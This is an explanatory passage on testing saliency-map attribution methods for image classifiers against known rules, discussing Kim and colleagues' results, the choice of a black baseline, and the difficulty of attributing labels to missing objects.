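With the simple rules, all methods except the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and two variants of backpropagation succeeded on average. But adding an irrelevant object to the image drew attribution away from the relevant one, even though the rule stayed the same. With the complex rules, integrated gradients only just reached the threshold on average, and many other methods fell below it. The integrated gradients maps highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user could not have told from them which rule the network followed.

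This is good evidence that a saliency map can fail even when the right answer is clear. It is weaker evidence about baselines, because Kim and colleagues compared methods, not different baselines for one method. The images also suit a black baseline unusually well, because black marks the background, where there is no object, and black pixels automatically get zero attribution.

The known rule also helps because most combinations of objects occur in training. Erasing a box therefore usually produces another ordinary image, and the network's output for that image is part of what it learned. The mixed images in the two-pixel example, by contrast, never occur, so this kind of test works best where the choice of baseline matters least.

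Even here, a map can't easily show that a label depends on something missing. If the label is 0 because the large box is missing, there is no object to mark, so the scoring scheme lists none. A black baseline can't give credit to the empty background, even though its emptiness is the reason for the label.

Kim and colleagues also kept the same objects and rules but replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, so erasing an object requires deciding what lies behind it. In the worst combinations of objects, every method fell far short of the threshold, even with the simple rules.
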